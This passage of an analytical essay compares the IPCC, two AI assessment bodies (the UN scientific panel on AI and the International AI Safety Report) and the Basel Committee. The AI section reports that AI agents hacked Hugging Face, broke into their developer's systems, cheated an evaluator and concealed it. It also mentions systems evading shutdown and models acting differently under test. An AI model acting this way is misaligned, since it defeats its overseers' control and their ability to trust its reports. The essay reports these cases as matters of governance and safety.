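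The ban on recommendations also protects the IPCC's legitimacy. Its procedures require summaries to be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". Advice on how far to cut emissions depends on how much one values future generations and who ought to pay, and governments disagree about both. A government that disliked the advice would have a motive to attack the accompanying science. Authors avoid much of this problem by writing conditional statements. For example, the sixth assessment gave the emission cuts consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and left governments to decide whether they wanted that limit.

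### A wrong date and some missing sentences

The IPCC's best-known mistake was Working Group II's 2007 statement that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date was far too early. The authors had taken it from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. Reviewers queried the passage before publication, but the authors did not correct it and the review editors let it stand. Delegates did not go over it, because it was in a regional chapter, not the summary. Glaciologists traced the error in late 2009, and the IPCC expressed regret in January 2010.

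According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the panel argued that no exercise of this kind can be completely free of errors. This is fair, but reviewers' queries had given the authors a chance to catch this one. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the procedures. In August 2010 the council judged the assessment process a success overall. It also recommended a stronger role for review editors, clearer rules on sources from outside scientific journals, a policy on conflicts of interest, an executive committee and more careful use of confidence terms. Working Group II had attached such terms to statements too vague to be proved wrong.

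Governments adopted many of these reforms within two years. At a session in Kampala, the IPCC (2011) revised its rules on the transparency and quality of reviews and on approval sessions. The procedures now include a protocol for investigating and correcting suspected errors. Governments did not create the executive director post that the council wanted, so the changes improved how reports are checked more than how the organisation is managed.

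Deletions by governments are harder to correct, because the text that remains is accurate. At the approval session for the 2014 mitigation summary, delegates removed figures that sorted countries' emissions by income group, and cut most of the section on international cooperation. Some governments feared that the grouping would affect what negotiators later expected of them. The public learned of the cuts because authors complained. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on cooperation, published his objections within weeks, and other authors argued about the episode in the journal *Science*. The deleted material remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

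A similar cut in 2023 became known because the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a reporting service run by IISD, had a team in the room. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland wanted the synthesis summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear. The text also changes before the final session. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) treats that session as the last of several rounds of revision. Governments sent nearly 14,000 written comments on the three summaries of the sixth assessment before the approval sessions opened, and authors who know what a delegation will refuse may leave it out of the draft.

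Scientists may also err towards caution without any pressure from governments. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that habits of restraint and fear of seeming alarmist lead climate scientists to understate future changes. One of their main examples was the 2007 report's projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The projection left out the possibility that ice sheets might begin to flow much faster, because models could not yet represent it. The sixth assessment's likely range, for a different set of scenarios, was 28 centimetres to about a metre.

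The evidence on temperature does not fit a general bias of this kind. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 older projections, including the IPCC's, with the warming that followed. Fourteen matched it after adjustment for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. The IPCC's 1990 report had projected too much warming. Brysse and colleagues relied on a handful of cases, and their argument is most convincing where a process is poorly understood but could do great damage. Loss of control over AI is a risk of that type, so an AI assessment that reported only what its authors could agree to quantify might leave out what governments most need to know.

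### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

Governments have failed at six sessions in a row to agree on when to publish the three volumes of the seventh assessment. After the fourth failure, Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) reported that nothing like it had happened before. The dispute concerns the global stocktake, in which the parties to the Paris climate agreement review their collective progress every five years. The next one ends at a summit in late 2028.

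Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes in time for that summit, according to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a slower schedule would allow better science, easier reviews and wider participation.

*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that remained at the session in Addis Ababa in October 2026. The earliest would deliver the last volume in September 2028, and the latest only ten months later, in July 2029. Even the earliest would deliver two of the three volumes after the stocktake's technical phase closes in June 2028, though still before ministers meet.

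Some of the resistance to a faster schedule may come from oil producers who would like the summit to go ahead without fresh evidence, but poorer countries do have trouble keeping up. Before the session resumed online in December, more than 30 African governments warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief, for its *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting, that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. Yet the least developed countries, which have the fewest officials to spare for reviews, are asking for the faster schedule. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted in October 2025 that both camps say they are defending inclusion.

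The dispute then extended to the budget, because the cost of next year's work depends on the timetable. The Addis Ababa session ended without a budget for 2027, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session described a "serious funding crisis". Without an approved budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has. Early on 4 December, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 and postponed the timetable decision to a session in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC announced that work on all planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

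Two features of the design made this worse. First, the reports come in cycles of about seven years and the stocktake comes every five, so they inevitably fall out of step. Governments recognized this in 2017 and set up a task group, which considered a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with interim updates, and special reports written for each stocktake, but could not agree on any of them. Second, governments settle procedural questions by consensus. The IPCC's principles allow a vote under the rules of the World Meteorological Organization when consensus proves impossible, but governments have repeatedly failed to agree on the timetable rather than hold one, presumably because they fear being outvoted in future disputes. A rule that last year's budget continues until they agree on a new one would at least have maintained funding.

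The American withdrawal is a separate problem from the deadlock, which began about two years earlier. President Trump ordered the withdrawal in a memorandum of 7 January 2026. The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so a country can only stop taking part, and the United States had in practice already done so. In March 2025 it missed a plenary session for the first time since the IPCC's foundation, and Carbon Brief found that the country paid nothing that year. NASA also ended its contract for the technical support unit of Working Group III.

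Other donors made up the difference when Washington cut its payments in 2017, but they have found it harder this time. The budget was under heavy pressure by the Bangkok session in March 2026, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). In November, scientists working on the new reports warned in an open letter of a funding crunch, according to Berwyn's *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (2026).

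American scientists are still writing chapters, with universities and charities helping to pay for their travel, so the reports should lose little credibility. The reports will lose some legitimacy in Washington, where officials can say they never approved the text. The damage would be greater for an AI assessment, because American companies own much of the evidence it would need.

### How far the reports have changed policy

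Negotiators use the reports. *The Politics of Approval* describes how sentences and figures from the summaries are repeated in ministers' speeches, press coverage and negotiations. The IPCC (2025) states that its sixth assessment fed directly into the first global stocktake. It is judging its own work, but the outcome supports the claim. The decision that governments adopted in Dubai in December 2023 repeats the assessment's figures for limiting warming to 1.5°C, which are emission cuts of 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. Saudi Arabia had kept the line about fossil fuels out of the synthesis summary nine months earlier, but the decision still called for a transition away from them, so deleting a subject from a summary evidently does not keep it off the agenda for good.

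The IPCC's influence on national policy is clearest in Britain's response to the October 2018 special report on warming of 1.5°C. Within days, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether the country's target was still adequate. The advisers recommended net-zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that law in June 2019. Protests and the falling price of renewable energy also favoured a stricter target, so nobody can know how Britain would have acted without the report.

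Governments have not always stood by what they approved. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate summit "welcome" that report, two months after agreeing its summary line by line. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990, when the first assessment appeared, and 2023. They might have risen faster without the IPCC, but no study can test this. There is good evidence that the reports gave negotiators a common set of numbers, but much weaker evidence that they reduced emissions. Governments could all accept the 43% figure without deciding which of them would make the cuts.

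## Assessing AI: the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The IPCC gives negotiators figures that their own governments have accepted, but each round of assessment takes five to seven years. Two newer bodies assess AI for governments and aim to report every year. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026. Both follow the IPCC's rule against telling governments what to do, but neither lets governments approve the text.

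### A chair, a writing team and government advisers

At Bletchley, governments agreed to support a shared report on the state of the science. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025. Bengio leads a team of writers, most of them from universities and independent research groups. About thirty governments, along with the European Union, the OECD and the UN, nominate advisers who comment on drafts. Bengio and the writers then decide what to print, so a government can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. Companies also comment, and reviewers of the 2026 edition included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

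A year between editions soon proved too long, so the team behind the *International AI Safety Report* issued a "Key Update" in October 2025. It covered models that reason step by step before answering and presented new evidence that they were hard to monitor and control. A second update, on safeguards, followed in November, and the second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. Later that month, Bengio described a growing risk from agents that run for long periods, have login credentials and internet access, and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The activity behind the OpenAI incident began about three months later.

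This arrangement is quick but fragile. No treaty or resolution obliges anyone to continue it, and it relies on Britain's AI Security Institute for its secretariat. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

### Forty members appointed by the General Assembly

The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. Governments adopted its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) by consensus as General Assembly resolution 79/325. It provides for forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write one summary report a year, and thematic briefs when they think it necessary. They may not deal with military AI.

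The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. An earlier draft, which the UN (2025) circulated in June, limited only nationality, and the UN's July draft limited only affiliation.

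Governments had created the Panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of members. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 UN members did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. The Inquirer reported that China and Russia both voted in favour. Two Americans took seats despite their government's opposition, which would have been very unlikely if members represented states.

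The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Bengio therefore leads both assessments, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had no leader in common.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names 21 people in its secretariat, which the UN's digital technology office coordinates. Nine are rapporteurs from across the UN system. Only three help with editing and drafting, and they answer to the Panel on questions of content. The resolution provided no new budget, so the Panel relies on existing UN resources and on voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic organisation.

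| | IPCC | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Two UN organisations founded it | General Assembly resolution | Agreement at a summit |
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteers per cycle | 40 appointed members | Chair, writers and over 100 contributing experts |
| Governments' say over the text | Written comments, then line-by-line approval of summaries | None before publication | Comments through nominated advisers |
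| Full report | Every five to seven years | Every year | About every year |
| Between full reports | Special reports | Thematic briefs | Key Updates |
| Subject | Climate science, impacts and responses | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Risks of general-purpose AI |

The UN design avoids the IPCC's current deadlock because the resolution itself requires an annual report, and no government can hold up the timetable. Each year the panel's members present their report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other groups. Governments can argue there about what the evidence means for policy, but they cannot negotiate the report's wording.

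The drawback of this independence is that governments accept much less when they vote for a list of forty names than when their delegates approve an IPCC summary. Governments also keep some control over the Panel's future. The General Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms at a review in 2027, and the next Secretary-General will propose the members who take over in 2029. If the Panel hopes to be renewed, it therefore has a reason to avoid offending too many governments at once.

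### Three months to a first report

The members had about three months between their first meeting and the preliminary report of 1 July 2026. They held more than sixty online meetings and met in person for three days in Madrid, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The report covers seven fields, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. One dissenting scientist therefore could not block a finding, whereas a single government can at the IPCC. However, readers cannot tell who disagreed or about what.

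The central warning is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. Governments therefore face what both assessments call an "evidence dilemma". They may regulate on weak evidence if they act early, but they may be too late if they wait.

The members also listed seven areas in which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, economic growth and the extent to which AI helps non-state actors make biological weapons. On jobs, they cited American research that found a relative fall in employment of about 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel included both results, though an assessment that had to please everyone could have left out either, and suggested that the countries' institutions might explain the difference.

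### A brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July report described AI systems that violated safety instructions "in laboratory settings" to avoid being shut down. OpenAI's agents were already doing something similar outside the laboratory. The Panel's first thematic brief was about that incident.

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents acted from May to July 2026, during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They hacked Hugging Face, broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

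The Panel published the brief on 21 September, about two months after the activity ended. Leaders launched their Call the same day, and the Security Council met on AI two days later with Bengio present. The members saved time by releasing an unedited version, which they can revise on the same page while keeping earlier versions available. Two months is very fast by the IPCC's standards but too slow for judging a capability threshold.

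*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, lists three conditions that Bengio said could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together in a real system. Someone had neglected basic cybersecurity, so the immediate lesson was an ordinary one. The members were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Stopping these agents did not show that people could stop more capable ones.

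The members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. They said this uncertainty was not evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. They described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar dangers, but made no recommendations.

Declining to give a probability was reasonable, given how limited the methods for estimating one are. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why nuclear engineers' methods transfer badly to AI. The engineers break an accident into smaller failures, estimate the chance of each and combine the results. This works when they can list the possible failures in advance, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system.

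A single published figure for the chance of all three of Bengio's conditions being met would have looked far more precise than the evidence allowed. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each condition had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. The conditions are also not independent, because a more capable agent will find more openings in its surroundings.

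Keeping recommendations out of the publicity proved harder. The press release said that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling" and quoted a Panel member as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards". Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story, then presented the brief as a call for action. Most people who hear about an assessment will never read it, so the ban on recommendations has to cover press releases too.

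The Panel's choice of subject also drew criticism. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why it chose this incident first and presented it as a problem of AI agents. They think the incident was a familiar failure of secure design and company oversight, which liability law could address. They also object to language that attributes motives to software, such as the statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group. The Panel's members had explained that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues think the brief often goes beyond such shorthand.

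The brief does deal with company conduct. It attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and it discusses liability and insurance. Poor security and poorly trained agents can also contribute to the same accident. The critics have a stronger objection to the choice of case. IPCC governments agree a report's scope before the writing begins, whereas the Panel's members can pick any subject for a brief. If the Panel published its reasons for each choice, it would be harder to accuse members of following the co-chairs' interests.

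### Evidence that companies hold

The Panel could write about the incident because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed it and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had investigated it. The resolution asks the Panel's members to analyse existing research but gives them no power to demand a company's records, so they would probably never learn of an incident that a developer kept secret.

The same weakness affects their annual reports. According to the July report, developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. About 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from private companies. A scientist who doubts a developer's safety test may have no way to repeat it, whereas a climate scientist can usually check a doubtful temperature record against another country's data. The model may also behave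 differently when it detects a test.

Company reviewers, like those who commented on the Safety Report, can correct mistakes about their employers' systems, but they can supply missing evidence only if their employers let them share it. An assessment body could ask each major developer for the same information every year and publish a list of which requests each one met, refused or ignored. This would need no new legal power, though companies might provide only what made them look good.

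### Results that date quickly or cannot be published

The July report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three to eight times between annual reports. Over a seven-year IPCC cycle, it would grow about four thousand times even at the slower rate. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, but an assessment on the IPCC's timetable would be useless for tracking AI capabilities.

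Shorter cycles leave less time for checking. The IPCC's last assessment drew about 200,000 review comments, while the Panel's forty members had three months to cover seven fields. Some of their findings will need correction, as the IPCC's glacier date did. It would be sensible to put test scores and incidents, which change quickly, into dated updates and use the annual report to explain how the tests work and why they may mislead.

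Some results are too dangerous to publish in full. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen would help others do the same. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. An assessment body could publish its conclusion and let a few trusted experts examine the evidence. Other readers would then have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence, which is hardest when the experts come from rival countries.

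The ban on military subjects adds to the difficulty. The Panel's members decided that misuse of chemical and biological technologies falls outside their mandate where it concerns the military, so they can discuss a terrorist's use of a model but not an army's. This limit may have made the Panel easier for governments to accept, but it excludes militaries from an assessment of AI's gravest risks, even though they are among the organisations best able to cause them.

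### Regions and expertise

The forty members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and eight members are from Africa. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI computing clusters and China has 15%, according to the July report, but together they have a tenth of the seats.

Some of the people who know most about frontier models will inevitably be left off the panel. But a wider membership brings in evidence that a group of frontier specialists could easily miss. The July report describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Such an error is a more immediate danger to a clinic there than loss of control over AI.

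China wants the Panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue, while the leaders behind the Call care most about controlling frontier models. Forty part-time members can hardly cover both thoroughly every year. They could leave the close study of frontier risks to the Safety Report and concentrate on what AI is doing in different countries. But the Panel has a stronger mandate from governments than the Safety Report, and it would then have less to say about the risks that a new institution would exist to manage.

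### Independence without rules

Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, examines the Panel's independence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The developing countries had wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the Panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke argues that too much government involvement damages an assessment's credibility, but that complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers.

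The Panel's co-chairs can hear governments' views at the Dialogue and, up to twice a year, in the General Assembly, but both come after the members have published. Governments can comment on drafts of the Safety Report without gaining a veto, and the Panel could invite comments on its annual report in the same way. Its briefs would probably have to be published without them, because even a short round of comments would delay the briefs by weeks.

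Oweke's point about procedure is harder to answer. The resolution did not settle how members should write reports, handle disagreements or manage conflicts of interest, because governments could not agree on detailed rules. In February, Britain urged the members to agree such rules among themselves and publish them. In October, Tucker and colleagues still complained of the Panel's "structural opacity".

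Financial ties make the gap more serious. Oweke notes that four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology companies. The limit of two members per affiliation does not prevent this, because it applies to each company separately. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Candidates and members must disclose their interests, but disclosure does not determine who should stay out of a discussion. A member with shares in a developer should not help write about that developer's accident, and with a written rule, colleagues would not have to ask the member to step aside.

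Jackson and colleagues argue that, even in technical work, who builds and checks a risk model cannot be cleanly separated from how the model works. A developer could choose assumptions that make its product look safe, and a government could do the same for a national champion, without falsifying any data. The best protection is to let outsiders see the assumptions and change them.

Governments also tried to protect the Panel from the UN itself. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for mandates and donations, and says that governments did not want the digital technology office to run the secretariat. The head of that office now coordinates the secretariat. On the day the July report came out, the UN's telecommunications agency and its partners announced a separate AI commission co-chaired by the head of the software company Salesforce, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose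 catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The timing may be a coincidence, but it did not help establish the Panel as the UN's single scientific voice on AI.

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects instead to the July report's definition of AI, comparing it with earlier official definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design to be more or less autonomous. The OECD dropped both references in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored the reference to design. The Panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention designers. Salvaggio fears that laws based on this wording will overlook the people responsible.

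The rest of the report is less concerning because, as Salvaggio acknowledges, it identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. Judges will also apply the definitions in their own countries' laws rather than the Panel's. But officials who had spent years negotiating the earlier wording would probably have noticed the change, which is another reason to let governments comment on drafts.

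### Checking whether an assessment works

Readers and citations are easy to count but say little about whether an assessment has done its job. These checks are more useful:

1. Compare the date of the newest important evidence with the date of publication, and then with the date of the decision that needed it. The September brief arrived in time for the Security Council's meeting. The next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, so it has a deadline to meet.
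2. Take the ten most important findings and count how many rest on information that only a developer could check. If the number does not fall over several years, the body has not gained real access.
3. Look for statements that could turn out to be wrong, and go back to them later. The members cannot responsibly put a number on loss of control, but they could forecast next year's test results or the number of serious incidents.
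4. See what happens after a mistake. A good body corrects the text publicly, keeps the old version and explains how the error got through.
5. Ask whether members who disagreed can publish their reasons. A "broad consensus" on a disputed risk is much more informative if readers know that three members thought the danger greater and two thought it smaller.
6. Watch how hostile governments argue. In February, American officials attacked the UN's right to run the Panel, before it had published any findings. If they later use its figures while still rejecting its authority, it will have given both sides some common facts without their consent.

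## Setting standards without legal force: how the Basel Committee works

Two governments can accept every finding of a scientific assessment and still regulate differently. The Basel Committee exists to narrow such differences in banking. Its standards are not legally binding, so its results depend on members implementing at home what their officials agreed in Basel.

### Officials who can commit their own agencies

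Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, each member sends a senior official, such as a deputy governor or a head of supervision, who should have the authority to commit the institution. Foreign ministries have no seats on the Committee. The Committee generally meets three times a year.

The Committee answers to a second group, the Governors and Heads of Supervision, who run its member institutions. They endorse major decisions, set the general direction of its work and appoint the chair for a three-year term, renewable once. If the experts cannot settle a dispute, it can therefore go to their own bosses, who have more freedom to compromise.

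Members' staff do much of the Basel Committee's work in expert groups. The Committee's *Organisation and governance* page lists four standing groups, covering risk assessment, supervision, standard-setting and outreach. Most of the small secretariat's professional staff are on temporary loan from members. They take home a detailed knowledge of the rules, but they also know that their next promotion will depend on a national agency. The secretariat's host, the Bank for International Settlements, earns its own income by providing banking services to central banks, so no government can put pressure on the Committee by withholding a contribution, as the United States did to the IPCC.

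The Basel Committee's goal explains its narrow membership. A rule about bank capital is useless if supervisors cannot apply it, and supervisors are the most likely to notice this problem. They can also discuss weak banks more frankly in a small group. Diplomats would probably be better at trading concessions on bank capital for concessions in other areas, such as fisheries, but the resulting capital rule might not make sense.

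The arrangement depends on these officials being able to keep their promises. Often they can, because many regulators write their own detailed rules. In the European Union, however, the main capital rules are laws that the European Parliament and national governments must agree to. In the United States, three agencies must act together and consult the public, and Congress may dislike the result.

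### From a draft to national law

A new standard normally goes through five steps:

1. Experts from member institutions draft a proposal, and the Committee agrees to publish it.
2. Anyone may comment in writing, normally for 90 days, or 45 for a technical amendment. The Committee publishes the comments unless their authors ask for confidentiality.
3. Banks work out how much capital they would need under the draft, and supervisors pool the figures in an impact study.
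4. The Committee adopts a final text by consensus and sets a date for applying it.
5. Each member puts the standard into its own rules. It may be stricter than the text. If it cannot copy the text literally, it should look for the closest equivalent.

The Committee must consult the public on its standards. It also issues guidelines and descriptions of sound practice, which do not carry the same duty to implement.

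Impact studies can lead governments to change their plans. In 2005, American regulators asked 26 banks to calculate their capital requirements under Basel II, the Committee's second major accord. The total was 15.5% lower than under the existing rules, and half of the banks reported a drop of more than 26%. The regulators had expected the total to stay roughly the same, so they delayed the rules and added safeguards.

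Even modest changes take time. In March 2024, the Committee proposed a remedy for window-dressing, where the largest banks shrink their balance sheets just before the date when supervisors measure their importance to the financial system. The Basel Committee (2026) published the final amendments on 16 October 2026, more than two and a half years later, and opened a new consultation on the wider method the same day.

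The three main accords are:

| Accord | Agreed | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 1988 | Minimum capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets, using a few fixed weights |
| Basel II | 2004 | Banks with their supervisor's permission may estimate risk with their own models |
| Basel III | 2010, completed in 2017 | More and better capital, minimum holdings of cash-like assets, limits on what models can save |

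### One ratio, two banks

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The 8% rule compares capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more.

Suppose a bank has lent 100 to companies and 100 to home buyers. Company loans have a weight of 100% and mortgages a weight of 35%, so its risk-weighted assets are 100 + 35 = 135. It needs capital equal to 8% of 135, which is 10.8.

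If the bank's own model lowers the weight on the company loans to 75%, its risk-weighted assets fall to 110 and it needs only 8.8 of capital, even though the loans haven't changed. Suppose two banks each hold these loans and 10.8 of capital. The one using the standard weights would report a capital ratio of 8.0%, and the one using the model would report 9.8%. An investor would think the second bank safer, although the same defaults would cost both banks the same amount.

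A model may produce a lower weight for a good reason, such as better information about the borrowers. To separate good reasons from bad ones, the Committee had 32 large banks assess the same borrowers for its *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013). Differences in their estimates could move a reported capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points, though 22 of the banks stayed within one point. The Committee also examined the actual books of more than 100 banks and traced up to three-quarters of the variation in their average risk weights to real differences in what they held.

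The results were worse for trading portfolios. In a companion study the same year, 15 banks calculated the capital needed for one identical, diversified portfolio, and their answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of that gap arose because supervisors had told certain banks to multiply their models' results by a larger safety factor. A common number can therefore hide differences between regulators as well as between banks.

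The Committee responded in the final part of Basel III with the output floor, which stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. For the bank in the example, the floor is 97.9, so it does not affect the model's figure of 110. If the model cut the company weight to 50%, risk-weighted assets would be 85, and the floor would raise the capital requirement from 6.8 to 7.8. A separate, crude rule ignores risk weights, so no model can lower it. It sets minimum capital at 3% of the bank's total exposures, which here comes to 6.

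The Committee had consulted on floors from 60% to 90%. European members, whose banks relied heavily on models, resisted a high floor, and the Governors and Heads of Supervision postponed a meeting planned for January 2017 because there was no deal to approve. They settled on 72.5% in December 2017, with several years to phase it in.

### Why countries outside the club followed

Officials from twelve countries negotiated the 1988 accord, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted it in some form. Non-members had made no commitment to adopt it, but they had several reasons to do so.

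One reason countries adopted the Basel rules was access to foreign markets. A bank that wants to open a branch in New York or London has to satisfy the regulators there that its home authority supervises it properly, and following the Basel rules is an easy way to show this. Investors and rating agencies also use Basel ratios to compare banks, so a bank without one may have to pay more to borrow. Some governments adopted the rules mainly to tell foreign investors that their country was well run.

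The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank added some pressure. Since 1999, when they review a country's financial system, they have checked its banking supervision against the Committee's Core Principles, which are separate from Basel II and III and more basic. But the Core Principles do not require a country to adopt Basel II or III, and Fund staff sometimes advised poorer countries to strengthen ordinary supervision first. The reviews are therefore a better explanation for why supervisors everywhere know the Committee's work than for why so many chose its most complicated rules.

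Those rules often suit developing countries badly. *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), a collection edited by Emily Jones, examines how governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America dealt with them. Basel II and III largely address the problems of big international banks, such as complex trading and the misuse of models. A supervisor with a small staff may have to spend its time on these problems even when the main danger at its banks is lending to the owners' relatives. And where agencies rate hardly any local companies, nearly every company loan gets the same 100% risk weight, so the scale of weights makes little difference.

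Some governments studied in Jones's collection adopted the Basel rules on paper but did little to enforce them. Others adopted only the parts they could use. Ethiopia, which then kept foreign banks out and had little need to impress foreign investors, mostly ignored the newer standards. The spread of a standard is therefore weak evidence that it suits the countries adopting it.

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Committee admitted China, India, Brazil and eleven others. Membership still depends on how much a country's banking sector matters to international financial stability, which excludes nearly all poor countries. Non-members can now comment early through a consultative group, and some attend working groups as observers.

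### Grading the members

Members also agree to let the others review their rules, under a programme the Committee began in 2012. A senior official from another member leads a small team of experts. They compare the regulations with the Basel text, question the authorities, estimate how much each difference matters for the country's banks, and award a grade.

By the end of 2016, it had graded every member's rules on risk-based capital:

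| Grade | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | Fifteen, including China, Japan, Switzerland and Brazil |
| Largely compliant | United States, South Korea, Indonesia |
| Materially non-compliant | European Union (one review for the nine EU countries then on the Committee) |
| Non-compliant | None |

Several of the fifteen jurisdictions, including China, Brazil and Switzerland, corrected their rules during their assessments. This is good evidence that reviews can change regulations without a penalty.

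The EU's response is good evidence of the limits. Assessors objected that the EU exempted banks from a capital charge on many derivatives trades and gave loans to small firms a discount, which cuts the capital required for such a loan by about 24%. If all the company loans in the earlier example were to small firms, the discount would reduce the requirement from 10.8 to about 8.9, almost as much as the bank's model did. The EU kept the exemption after the review and later extended the discount to larger loans. Foreign regulators did not shut out European banks, and investors could hardly avoid them.

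The programme may thus work best on jurisdictions that need foreigners' trust. The Committee has no counterpart to the FATF's public lists.

The grades also measure a country's rules more than its supervision. Russia was among the fifteen, and its grade was published in March 2016. Seventeen months later its central bank had to rescue Otkritie, the country's largest private bank. Russia's regulations may have matched the Basel text, but that did not ensure that bank examiners checked loans closely enough.

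### What the rules missed before 2008

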